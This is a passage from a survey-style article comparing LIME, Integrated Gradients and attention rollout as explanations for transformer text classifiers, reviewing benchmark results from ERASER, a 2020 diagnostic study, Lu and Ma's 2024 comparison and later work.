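Rollout also doesn't account for the vectors that the attention weights combine. Each layer first transforms every token's vector into a "value vector", then mixes these in proportions set by the attention weights. A token may receive a large weight even though its value vector has no effect on the rest of the network. Rollout leaves out the small feed-forward network at the end of each layer and the rescaling steps in between, too.

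Lopardo and colleagues made the omission explicit by deriving formulas for a classifier with a single attention layer. For one head and a text without repeated words, LIME's score for token $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\,\big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention from CLS to the token, $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $W_\ell$ holds the weights of the final layer. The symbols with $h$ are the corresponding quantities for the "unknown" token that LIME puts in the word's place. The plain gradient also depends on $v_t$ and $W_\ell$. Rollout on such a model would keep only $\alpha_t$, because mixing in the identity doesn't change the order of the words. Suppose that one word has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value vector that the final layer turns into 0, and that another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector that it turns into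 −1. The second word is solely responsible for the negative output, and rollout ranks the first word higher.

The formula also shows that LIME has a baseline, the "unknown" token that replaces deleted words, though users seldom think of it as one. A word scores near zero if it contributes about as much as that token would. Lopardo and colleagues proved their results only for one layer without skip connections or feed-forward networks, and they warn that the approximations may not carry over to deeper models. The point about rollout's missing terms doesn't depend on that proof, because rollout's definition omits them at any depth.

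### How rollout changes with depth

In July 2026 Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, examined what repeated multiplication does to the rollout matrix. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how different the rows of a matrix are when every row consists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

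The coefficient is 0 if all the rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows have no overlap with each other. The first-layer table in the worked example has a coefficient of 0.6.

Multiplying matrices of this kind tends to make their rows more alike. If $W^{(\ell)}$ is the averaged attention table of layer $\ell$, before mixing, then

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1 + \kappa(W^{(\ell)})}{2}$$

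Each factor is below 1, but the product doesn't have to approach zero, because the factors could approach 1 in later layers. Mixing in the identity matrix also slows the process, so with many tokens a single layer can't reduce the differences by much more than half. Still, if each of 12 layers had a coefficient of 0.6 after this mixing, the upper bound for the whole product would be about 0.002.

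Biccari and colleagues trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, using one token per measurement. The coefficient of the average rollout matrix was 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, while prediction accuracy hardly changed. With 11 layers, all the rows of the matrix were practically the same.

These models were not text classifiers, and they averaged the final vectors of all positions instead of reading a CLS token. But if the same thing happens in a 12-layer BERT, the CLS row will be nearly identical to any other token's row. The scores would then show which tokens attract attention across the whole network, but very little about what reaches the position the classifier reads.

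Scores can differ between tokens even when all rows are identical, since every row could favour the same few. In the trained models, the common row mildly favoured some measurements. Its total difference from an even split was between 0.13 and 0.16, on a scale that runs almost to 2. In models with random weights the difference was 0.018, so training had some effect on the scores. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads, not as a faithful explanation of a prediction. They found almost no correlation between its full ranking of the measurements and one from a gradient-based method, although the two rankings shared at least half of their top six on average.

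### Access, cost and hidden choices

The three methods place different demands on the person who uses them.

| | LIME | Integrated Gradients | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs for altered texts | Embeddings and gradients | Attention weights of every layer |
| Typical work per text | 5,000 runs of the classifier | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | One run and some matrix products |
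| Same scores on every run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Positive and negative scores | Yes | Yes, if summed over the embedding | No |
| Specific to a category | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main choices | Number of copies, kernel width, replacement for missing words | Baseline, number of steps, probability or logit | Averaging of heads, equal share for the skip connection |

LIME is the only one of the three that works on a classifier behind a web service or on one without gradients, such as a random forest. Integrated Gradients needs a model whose gradients software can compute, and rollout needs a transformer. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for models in which every token can attend to every other token. They caution that in left-to-right models, rollout will favour the earliest tokens unless the user corrects for this.

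The last row of the table is as important as the others for interpreting test results. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among its inputs and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. LIME's scores depend on how it alters the text, and Integrated Gradients' scores depend on the baseline and the path from it to the input. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices along with the scores. For example, deletion tests of Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline and with a MASK baseline evaluate two different word rankings.

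Computing time affects the choices too. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes for a prediction by a large image network. With a transformer, too, running the classifier takes almost all the time. For 1,000 test texts, LIME's default setting takes 5 million runs, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes 100,000 gradient calculations (each requiring a few times as much computation as a plain run), and rollout takes 1,000 runs. An experimenter with limited computing time will be tempted to cut LIME's copies to a few hundred, where its scores are least stable, and a poor deletion score may then reflect the small number of copies more than the method itself.

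## The first text benchmarks: ERASER and the 2020 diagnostic study

DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER with code so that other researchers could compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for their own classifiers. They call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, but researchers in 2026 still use both measures. Their results favoured LIME over gradients. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), a second benchmark, used two of the same data sets, and its results favoured gradients over LIME.

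### The texts and annotations in ERASER

ERASER combines seven existing data sets. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions that need common sense. In MultiRC, the classifier decides whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. In FEVER it checks claims against source texts, in BoolQ it answers yes/no questions from Wikipedia passages, and in Movie Reviews it labels reviews as positive or negative. In Evidence Inference, it reads a full article on a clinical trial and predicts whether a treatment increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. These articles average 4,761 tokens, compared with about 28 for a CoS-E question.

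DeYoung and colleagues call the evidence that people marked in a text a human rationale. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence has an adult who "holds a stick" and the second has an adult walking away "empty-handed". The annotators marked those words as the contradiction.

Rationales of this kind are often sufficient but incomplete, since an annotator can stop once the answer is clear. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive annotations on parts of three data sets, including trial reports that took medical professionals an average of 31 minutes each to mark. The original annotations cover about 7% of the text in the validation film reviews, while the exhaustive annotations cover 19% of the text in a set of 50 reviews.

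ERASER uses the rationales only in its plausibility scores, which are high when an attribution ranks the human-marked words near the top. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores don't use them.

### LIME's lead in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues scored tokens with LIME, plain gradients and attention, using the same classifier for all three methods on a given data set. For five data sets, the classifier was BERT followed by an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in order. The LSTM let the classifier handle texts longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. A single attention layer then combined the LSTM's vectors into one, and the weights it gave those vectors are the attention scores. For the very long texts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference, they replaced BERT with a fixed vector for each word.

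The results below are averages over the five cuts from 1% to 50% of tokens. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Scores | Movie Reviews, compr. | Movie Reviews, suff. | FEVER, compr. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, compr. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
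| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven data sets. Gradients did best on Evidence Inference, where the classifier was poor and removing any method's top words lowered its confidence by less than 0.05 on average. Attention and gradients sometimes did no better than random scores. On FEVER, attention's top words were no more sufficient than random words, and the gradient method's top words were slightly less sufficient than random words.

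The film review results also show that a method can score well on faithfulness but poorly on plausibility. LIME led on both deletion measures, but its agreement with the human rationales was only 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. Attention agreed best, at 0.417. On e-SNLI, LIME led on human agreement as well.

LIME may have had an advantage here, because it fits its scores to the same kind of incomplete text that the test uses.

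### What thresholds and averages hide

Take LIME's comprehensiveness of 0.187 on the film reviews. In a review of average length, the five cuts remove about 8, 39, 77, 155 and 387 tokens. The formula also counts the intact review, where the drop is zero, and divides by six. The five average drops behind LIME's score must then add up to about 1.12. Two invented sets of drops with that total show how little it pins down:

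| | 1% removed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fall | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.187 |
| Late fall | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.187 |

The first ranking has influential words among its top eight tokens. Deleting tokens in the second ranking's order has little effect until half the review is gone, when deleting them at random might also do considerable damage. The first ranking looks much better at the 5% cut, but the second looks slightly better at the 20% cut, the only cut Sanyal and Ren used.

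Averaging over texts loses just as much detail. A mean drop of about 0.19 could come from similar drops in every review, or from drops of 0.75 in a quarter of the reviews and none in the rest.

A given percentage also covers fewer tokens in a short text. A sentence pair in e-SNLI has about 27 tokens, so 1% is a fraction of a token and 10% is fewer than three. For sufficiency, the classifier therefore has to judge the pair from at most three tokens at three of the five cuts. This probably explains much of the gap between LIME's sufficiency on e-SNLI (0.389) and on film reviews (0.093), where even the 1% cut keeps about eight tokens.

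### The 2020 diagnostic study

Atanasova and colleagues compared several families of explanation methods on several kinds of classifier, which earlier studies had rarely done together. Their three tasks used the film reviews from ERASER, e-SNLI, and tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral. For each task they trained BERT, an LSTM and a CNN (a simpler network that detects patterns in short runs of words). They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points and averaged the results.

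Atanasova and colleagues tested six methods. Three use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Occlusion blanks one token at a time and records the change in output. Shapley sampling averages a token's effect over many random combinations of other tokens. The sixth method was LIME. The gradient methods produce a vector for each token, with one number per embedding dimension, so the researchers tried two ways of reducing it to a single score: averaging the numbers and taking the vector's length.

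The study scored each method on five properties, including agreement with human rationales and how well the scores indicate the model's confidence. To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked tokens in steps of 10%, from none to all, starting with the highest-scored. At each step they computed the classifier's F1 score over the whole test set. F1 measures how well a classifier's predictions match the correct labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve is called AUC-TP, where TP stands for "threshold-performance". The printed formula uses the drop in performance, which would make a larger area better. But Atanasova and colleagues treat lower results as better, so the reported numbers are presumably areas under the F1 curve itself. On that reading, a result of 38 means that F1 averaged about 0.38 across the full range of masking.

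| Classifier and task | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Gradient, length | Input × gradient, length | Input × gradient, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 48.1 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 57.0 |
| BERT, reviews | 59.0 | 65.8 | 69.0 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 64.5 |
| BERT, tweets | 42.2 | 53.0 | 52.2 | 39.3 | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 56.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 47.1 |
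| CNN, reviews | 59.1 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |
| CNN, tweets | 65.8 | 64.7 | 61.2 | 35.7 | 35.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 51.9 | 51.1 | 54.7 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 49.5 |
| LSTM, reviews | 44.4 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 43.6 |
| LSTM, tweets | 55.0 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 37.2 | 36.8 | 48.7 |

The two length-based gradient methods beat LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion in all nine rows. On BERT, LIME came next and Shapley sampling trailed it on every task. On the LSTM, Shapley sampling was slightly ahead of LIME on every task, and on the CNN it was ahead on two of the three.

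Random scores got 56.1 on e-SNLI, 49.3 on the reviews and 56.5 on the tweets. Atanasova and colleagues give one random result per task, not one for each architecture, which makes the baseline hard to use. With the LSTM, every method beat the random score on the film reviews, but that LSTM had an F1 of only 0.57 before any masking, and a curve that starts low has a small area whatever the ranking. With BERT on the same reviews, the best gradient result was about the same as random. The Shapley result for BERT on e-SNLI is identical to the random one, including the standard deviation, which looks like a copying error.

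The choice between average and length mattered more than the choice of gradient method. For input × gradient on BERT, switching from length to average raised the area on e-SNLI from 37.1 to 57.0, which is no better than random. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens, but the plain gradient scored 38.0 both ways. A more likely cause is that positive and negative entries cancel in an average, since standard software for the plain gradient takes absolute values first, leaving nothing to cancel.

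### Two benchmarks, opposite rankings

On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness in ERASER was more than twice the gradient's. But in the diagnostic study, LIME trailed the gradient by 10 points on BERT and by 22 on the CNN. Neither study isolates the reason for this disagreement, and their designs differ in almost every way that could explain it.

ERASER tracks the probability of the original prediction, while the diagnostic study tracks F1, which changes only when a predicted category changes and can rise if masking turns a wrong answer into a right one. ERASER mostly removes small portions of the text. The diagnostic study has no measurement between 0% and 10% masking, and half its curve comes from texts with more than half their tokens masked. The two benchmarks also used different classifiers.

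LIME may also have used too few altered copies of each text. The number can be roughly estimated from the study's computation figures, because occlusion runs the classifier once per token. With BERT, LIME took about 0.4 times as much computation as occlusion on e-SNLI but 48 times as much on tweets. If every run takes about the same computation, LIME used some ten copies per sentence pair and a thousand per tweet, against its default of 5,000. With BERT, LIME came closest to the gradients on tweets. Its worst loss was on tweets with the CNN, where the same calculation gives about 22 copies per tweet. But too few copies can't be the whole explanation, because LIME seems to have used thousands per film review with BERT and still lost by 10 points.

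In the diagnostic study, occlusion and Shapley sampling scored worse than the gradient methods throughout, even though both work by removing words, as the test itself does. This weakens the suspicion that word-removal methods always do best on word-removal tests.

Neither benchmark tested Integrated Gradients or attention rollout. ERASER first appeared in 2019, before Abnar and Zuidema published rollout. Its attention scores come from one layer on top of the network, so they don't test the effect of multiplying attention through all 12 layers of BERT. Integrated Gradients was already available, and both papers cite it.

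The closest method to Integrated Gradients in either study is input × gradient, which is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and a single step. The version that did badly averaged the scores across each token's embedding dimensions. Averaging ranks tokens in the same order as summing, which is the usual practice with Integrated Gradients. This is a reason for caution about summing, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients itself works badly, because a single step omits the averaging of gradients along the path that the method was designed to provide.

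### The same measures in later tools

ERASER's measures have outlasted its classifiers. The Python library *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2023) runs LIME, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a Shapley method on a transformer with a few lines of code and prints a table of test results. Five of its six measures come from ERASER, including averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The sixth compares an attribution with the effect of removing each token individually. *ferret*'s documentation lists AUC-TP only as a planned addition, and the library doesn't support rollout.

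Researchers have kept the names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" but changed how the metrics are calculated. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports the averaged versions alongside "soft" ones, which need no cut-off. The soft versions randomly blank part of each token's embedding in proportion to its score. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its embedding values in the sufficiency test and about 20% in the comprehensiveness test.

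*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing attention layers from large language models affects explanations. It uses cuts of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% but omits ERASER's 1% and 5% cuts, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The paper cites ERASER's results as a reason for testing LIME and a Shapley method instead of attention, so the 2020 ranking still influences which methods researchers test.

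In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* replaced probabilities with a count of changed predictions and averaged over every possible number of tokens, so there are no cuts to choose. Its comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which removing the top tokens changes the predicted category. Its sufficiency is the share in which keeping only those tokens leaves the category unchanged. Higher sufficiency is therefore better, the opposite of ERASER's convention, under which 0.9 would be a terrible score.

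## All three methods on the same classifiers: the 2024 comparison by Lu and Ma

The two early benchmarks left out Integrated Gradients and attention rollout, so they couldn't rank the three methods. In 2024, Lu and Ma ran all three on the same texts and classifiers. LIME did far better than the other two, and rollout did worst. However, the texts were unusually short, and the paper omits several settings that affect the scores.

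### Texts, classifiers and tests

Lu and Ma fine-tuned (further trained) BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on each of three tasks. SST-2 contains short film review texts labelled positive or negative. SNIPS contains requests to a voice assistant, labelled with one of seven intents. For example, "find an album called just call me stupid" is a search for a creative work. 20Newsgroups contains posts from 20 discussion groups. Both models classified over 90% of the test texts correctly in SST-2 and over 97% in SNIPS, but only about 74% in 20Newsgroups.

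The comparison covered LIME, Integrated Gradients, rollout, raw attention weights, input × gradient and Shapley values. It scored all six on log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, replacing each removed word with the padding token. Deleting the words instead gave similar results on BERT and the same results on RoBERTa.

Lu and Ma explained only a small set of texts for each task:

| | SST-2 | SNIPS | 20Newsgroups |
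|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, texts explained | 152 | 188 | 89 |
| BERT, average length in words | 7.39 | 7.35 | 23.66 |
| RoBERTa, texts explained | 164 | 194 | 78 |
| RoBERTa, average length in words | 8.88 | 7.50 | 29.03 |

Lu and Ma also used GPT-4 to rank the words of each text by their importance for the category. They gave it the text and the category but no access to the classifier, and used its rankings in place of an expert's. On samples from SST-2 and SNIPS, GPT-4's rankings had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86 with those of a human researcher.

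### LIME's lead on 20Newsgroups

The paper prints exact scores only for 20Newsgroups. Lower log-odds, higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Scores | BERT, log-odds | BERT, compr. | BERT, suff. | RoBERTa, log-odds | RoBERTa, compr. | RoBERTa, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −5.97 | 0.887 | −0.057 | −5.47 | 0.839 | −0.087 |
| LIME | −3.51 | 0.688 | 0.136 | −3.13 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
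| GPT-4 | −3.27 | 0.585 | 0.307 | −3.43 | 0.575 | 0.337 |
| Raw attention | −2.23 | 0.435 | 0.419 | −0.95 | 0.202 | 0.628 |
| Input × gradient | −1.17 | 0.268 | 0.560 | −1.24 | 0.232 | 0.516 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.96 | 0.216 | 0.613 | −1.25 | 0.224 | 0.522 |
| Attention rollout | −0.63 | 0.133 | 0.682 | −0.58 | 0.122 | 0.645 |

LIME ranks first, Integrated Gradients second and attention rollout third on both classifiers and all three measures. Assuming natural logarithms, BERT's log-odds mean that removing LIME's top words leaves a geometric mean of about 3% of the original probability, compared with 38% for Integrated Gradients and 53% for rollout.

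Shapley values do much better than LIME, so LIME's scores are well below what an attribution method can reach on these posts. Rollout does worse than the raw attention weights it's built from, and on BERT its comprehensiveness is less than a third of theirs.

Lu and Ma plot the scores for SST-2 and SNIPS and describe the results in words. Shapley values did best on SST-2, followed by LIME and GPT-4, which were roughly equal. On SNIPS, LIME and Shapley values were about equal and GPT-4 was in the middle. LIME beat the gradient and attention methods on both data sets, but Lu and Ma don't rank Integrated Gradients against rollout in the text.

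### GPT-4's guesses

GPT-4 guessed its rankings without running the classifier, yet on 20Newsgroups they beat Integrated Gradients and attention rollout on every measure. For RoBERTa, they also beat LIME on log-odds and matched it on comprehensiveness. Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible, and that researchers could design methods to achieve both.

A simpler explanation is that the classifiers relied on ordinary topic words, which a competent reader could pick out. For one post in the paper, about chips for voice synthesis, GPT-4 listed "voice", "synthesis", "chips", "time", "date" and "stamp". A high deletion score on such posts is therefore weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the classifier. The low scores are more informative, because Integrated Gradients and rollout had access to the classifier's internals and still identified the decisive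 words less well than GPT-4, which guessed from the text and its category.

The paper offers little direct evidence on plausibility. The methods' full word rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. LIME and Shapley values shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on SST-2 and SNIPS, but the texts average only seven to nine words. Two random sets of four words from a seven-word text would share 57% of their words on average.

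### How the choice of texts affects the result

Lu and Ma kept only texts in which the tokenizer left every word as a single token, to make the explanations easier for people to check. This also avoids having to match LIME's word scores to the other methods' token scores. But the filter favours short texts, because each additional word might be split. If the tokenizer split one word in 20, an eight-word text would pass 66% of the time and a 200-word text almost never. The 20Newsgroups test set has 7,019 posts, but Lu and Ma explained 89 for BERT and 78 for RoBERTa.

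Short texts are easier for LIME to explain. With seven distinct words, its default number of copies would cover every combination of present and missing words, and the instability that Burger and colleagues found on long film reviews would hardly arise. LIME therefore led on SST-2 and SNIPS under conditions that were nearly ideal for it. The newsgroup posts are a somewhat harder test, since 24 distinct words have almost 17 million combinations, but they are still far shorter than ERASER's film reviews.

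The filter also removes posts with rare names and technical terms, which tokenizers often split. Such words can be strong clues to a newsgroup's subject, and the three methods might rank differently on posts that contain them.

### Missing settings

Lu and Ma write that Integrated Gradients starts from "a given baseline" but don't say which one. If it was zero or MASK, the scores measure each word's contribution relative to one kind of blank, while the test replaces the word with a different kind. They also don't report the number of steps or how they reduced each token's 768 numbers to one score. The choice of reduction method strongly affected Atanasova and colleagues' results.

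The settings may not have suited Integrated Gradients. In the table, input × gradient, the single-step version of the method, did better on all three measures with BERT and about equally well with RoBERTa, so averaging gradients along a path brought no benefit. The method may be weak on these classifiers, but an unsuitable baseline could have the same effect. A better configuration might narrow LIME's lead, though it would have to raise comprehensiveness on BERT from 0.216 to 0.688 to eliminate it.

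The paper also doesn't report how many copies LIME used. The number hardly matters for seven-word texts, but too few copies would have lowered LIME's scores on the longer posts. Also missing is the number of words removed to get the 20Newsgroups scores. Removing ten words from a 24-word post tests much more of a ranking than removing two, so the order of the methods could depend on that number.

### Chance results

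The paper has no random baseline, which matters most for the weakest methods. Rollout's comprehensiveness of 0.133 on BERT may be no better than that of randomly chosen words. Any claim that rollout is partly faithful needs that comparison, but LIME's lead over the other two methods doesn't depend on it. The 2026 ICE study later compared explanations of BERT with random ones.

The paper also gives no confidence intervals, but the scores allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. If the drop in probability for every post lies between 0 and 1, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of an average over 89 posts can't be much more than 0.05. LIME's lead of 0.47 over Integrated Gradients in comprehensiveness on BERT is far too large to be due to which posts were sampled. Integrated Gradients leads rollout by only 0.08, about one and a half times the standard error of that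 difference if the errors are independent. Rollout also came last on RoBERTa, but this only partly confirms the result because the two sets of posts may overlap.

These estimates don't cover chance differences between training runs. Atanasova and colleagues averaged over five trained models of each kind, while Lu and Ma report a single set of scores for each classifier.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients on longer texts

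*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found a similar order among families of methods. It measured comprehensiveness on SST-2, IMDb film reviews and AG News articles. Shapley-type methods that alter the input did best, gradient methods came second, and purely attention-based methods were clearly weaker.

The order of LIME and Integrated Gradients is less stable. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to make language models easier to explain by converting them, and for comparison they tested standard explanation methods on ordinary fine-tuned models. They ran LIME with 3,000 copies of each text, using MASK in place of missing words. They used Sequential Integrated Gradients, the variant with a separate baseline for each word, instead of plain Integrated Gradients. They averaged comprehensiveness scores over nine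 cuts, from 10% to 90% of the tokens, and over about 2,000 texts per data set.

They also ran the Sequence Pointing Game, a test that removes no words. It joins texts from different categories, such as a sports report and a technology report, and applies the method to explain each category in turn. The score is the average share of positive attribution that falls on the text from the category being explained.

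| Classifier and data set | LIME, compr. | Sequential IG, compr. | LIME, pointing | Sequential IG, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 0.450 | 0.270 | 80.3% | 64.8% |
| BERT, IMDb | 0.515 | 0.293 | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| BERT, HateXplain | 0.226 | 0.373 | 57.6% | 66.4% |
| DistilBERT, AG News | 0.526 | 0.308 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.586 | 0.472 | 61.1% | 60.7% |
| DistilBERT, HateXplain | 0.316 | 0.411 | 56.5% | 58.6% |
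| RoBERTa, AG News | 0.193 | 0.196 | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 0.211 | 0.381 | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa, HateXplain | 0.280 | 0.442 | 58.6% | 66.7% |

LIME has the higher comprehensiveness on news and film reviews with BERT and DistilBERT, but never with RoBERTa. In Lu and Ma's comparison, however, LIME led by a wide margin on RoBERTa. The two studies used different versions of Integrated Gradients, different replacement tokens and texts of different lengths, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which of these differences caused the conflict.

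Text length alone doesn't explain these results, because HateXplain posts have a median of 25 tokens, close to the length of the newsgroup posts, and LIME loses on them with all three classifiers. A general advantage for methods that remove words doesn't explain them either, because Shapley sampling also removes words. On AG News, LIME matched Shapley sampling with BERT (0.450 against 0.440) but got little more than half its score with RoBERTa (0.193 against 0.356). The problem seems to be LIME, or its implementation, on RoBERTa.

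The same method scores best on the pointing game and comprehensiveness in eight of the nine rows, and in the ninth the top methods nearly tie on both. LIME's lead on AG News with BERT and DistilBERT therefore does not come only from deleting words. With BERT on film reviews, however, LIME's large lead in comprehensiveness shrinks to one percentage point on the pointing game. The pointing game has a weakness too, because its joined texts, like texts with deleted words, are unlike anything in the training data.

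Attention gets exactly 50% in the pointing game on all three classifiers because its scores are the same whichever category is being explained. If it puts 70% of its score on the sports report, it is 70% right for one category and 30% right for the other, which averages 50%. Rollout would get 50% for the same reason, apart from any score it gives to special tokens.

### DeepFaith's text results

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce explanations and compared it with existing methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients. Their text classifiers were an LSTM and a transformer, each on IMDb and AG News. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

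| Data set and classifier | Integrated Gradients, deletion | LIME, deletion | Integrated Gradients, insertion | LIME, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 0.167 | 0.551 | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| IMDb, transformer | 0.307 | 0.638 | 0.766 | 0.817 |
| AG News, LSTM | 0.375 | 0.284 | 0.838 | 0.908 |
| AG News, transformer | 0.545 | 0.285 | 0.808 | 0.816 |

On deletion, Integrated Gradients performs best on film reviews and LIME performs best on news, whichever classifier is used. The average ranks over all ten of the paper's faithfulness measures show the same split. On insertion, LIME performs best in every row.

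The settings make these results poor evidence about LIME. Guo and colleagues gave it only ten altered copies of each text, compared with its default of 5,000. For a 200-word review, LIME then has to estimate up to 200 coefficients from ten numbers. Wang and colleagues count a median of 256 tokens per text for IMDb and 50 for AG News, so having so few copies would do more harm on IMDb's film reviews, where LIME lost.

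The Integrated Gradients results on AG News also look wrong. They match the plain gradient results to three decimals on eight of the ten measures with the LSTM and on nine with the transformer, while the two methods' scores clearly differ on IMDb. Two different methods are unlikely to agree so closely across a whole test set, so the AG News rows may contain plain-gradient scores under both names. If so, only the IMDb results compare LIME with Integrated Gradients, and LIME had too few copies there.

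### Comparisons that don't delete words

Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared LIME, Integrated Gradients and a visualisation of attention weights on five transformers, from the small TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge. Of these three, LIME had the best overall score on every model, for both film reviews and tweets, though a Shapley method narrowly beat it on tweets with BERT-base. But none of the four measures used to calculate that score is a deletion test, and the attention method isn't rollout.

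LIME's largest advantage was in agreement with the words that three machine-learning experts had marked in 100 texts per data set. On film reviews with BERT-base, LIME scored 0.698 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.060. This agreement measures plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human answer keys to test faithfulness applies to it.

Another measure, consistency, compares pairs of models trained from different random starting points to check whether pairs with similar attention weights also have similar explanations. Attention visualisation scored 0.9999 every time, which is unsurprising because its explanations are made of attention weights. The combined scores are also unreliable. The paper defines them as a plain average of the four measures, with robustness reversed so that higher is better. For Integrated Gradients on film reviews with BERT-base, that average is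 0.573, but the paper prints 0.7199.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by team members Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, used the same four measures, and its results also favoured LIME. It tested input × gradient instead of Integrated Gradients.

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (April 2026), Kancharla compared Integrated Gradients, rollout and Kernel SHAP (a Shapley method) on a DistilBERT classifier for SST-2. Integrated Gradients highlighted sentiment words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Rollout often favoured the CLS token, punctuation and common function words. Kancharla concluded that Integrated Gradients was highly faithful and that rollout was unreliable on its own.

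This agrees with the order that Lu and Ma found, but it adds little support, because Kancharla judged faithfulness by inspecting the highlighted words. Kancharla defines faithfulness as how far those words "plausibly influence" the prediction, so if a classifier relied on punctuation, a faithful explanation of it would look unfaithful. Kancharla also credits Integrated Gradients with stable scores when the same sentence is explained repeatedly, but the method has no random element, so this stability isn't evidence of faithfulness.

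## Attention rollout tested on BERT and other transformers

Lu and Ma ranked attention rollout last on newsgroup posts, but they explained fewer than 90 posts per classifier and had no random baseline. Han and colleagues tested rollout on up to 2,000 texts per data set and removed tokens in both orders. On BERT, rollout usually did worse than the attention weights of the last layer alone. On one data set, rollout's ranking did worse than the same ranking reversed.

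### Rollout and last-layer attention

Han and colleagues used BERT-base classifiers for Amazon product reviews, Yelp business reviews, and film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB. The classifiers label 92% to 96% of test texts correctly. An appendix adds AG News, which has four article categories. The scores below are areas under the AOPC values obtained by removing 10% to 90% of tokens.

No area in the paper exceeds 0.8, which fits a horizontal axis running from 0.1 to 0.9. If the axis has that range, rollout's area of 0.327 on Amazon reviews means an average drop in probability of about 0.41.

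| Data set | Rollout, most-relevant-first | Last-layer attention, most-relevant-first | Rollout, least-relevant-first | Last-layer attention, least-relevant-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.327 | 0.424 | 0.166 | 0.133 |
| Yelp | 0.282 | 0.412 | 0.130 | 0.093 |
| SST-2 | 0.329 | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.249 |
| IMDB | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.126 | 0.158 |
| AG News | 0.300 | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.152 |

Higher is better in the first two columns of scores, and lower is better in the last two. Last-layer attention scores better than rollout in both orders on Amazon, Yelp and SST-2. Rollout scores better in both orders on IMDB, though by only 0.004 in the most-relevant-first order, and each method scores better in one order on AG News.

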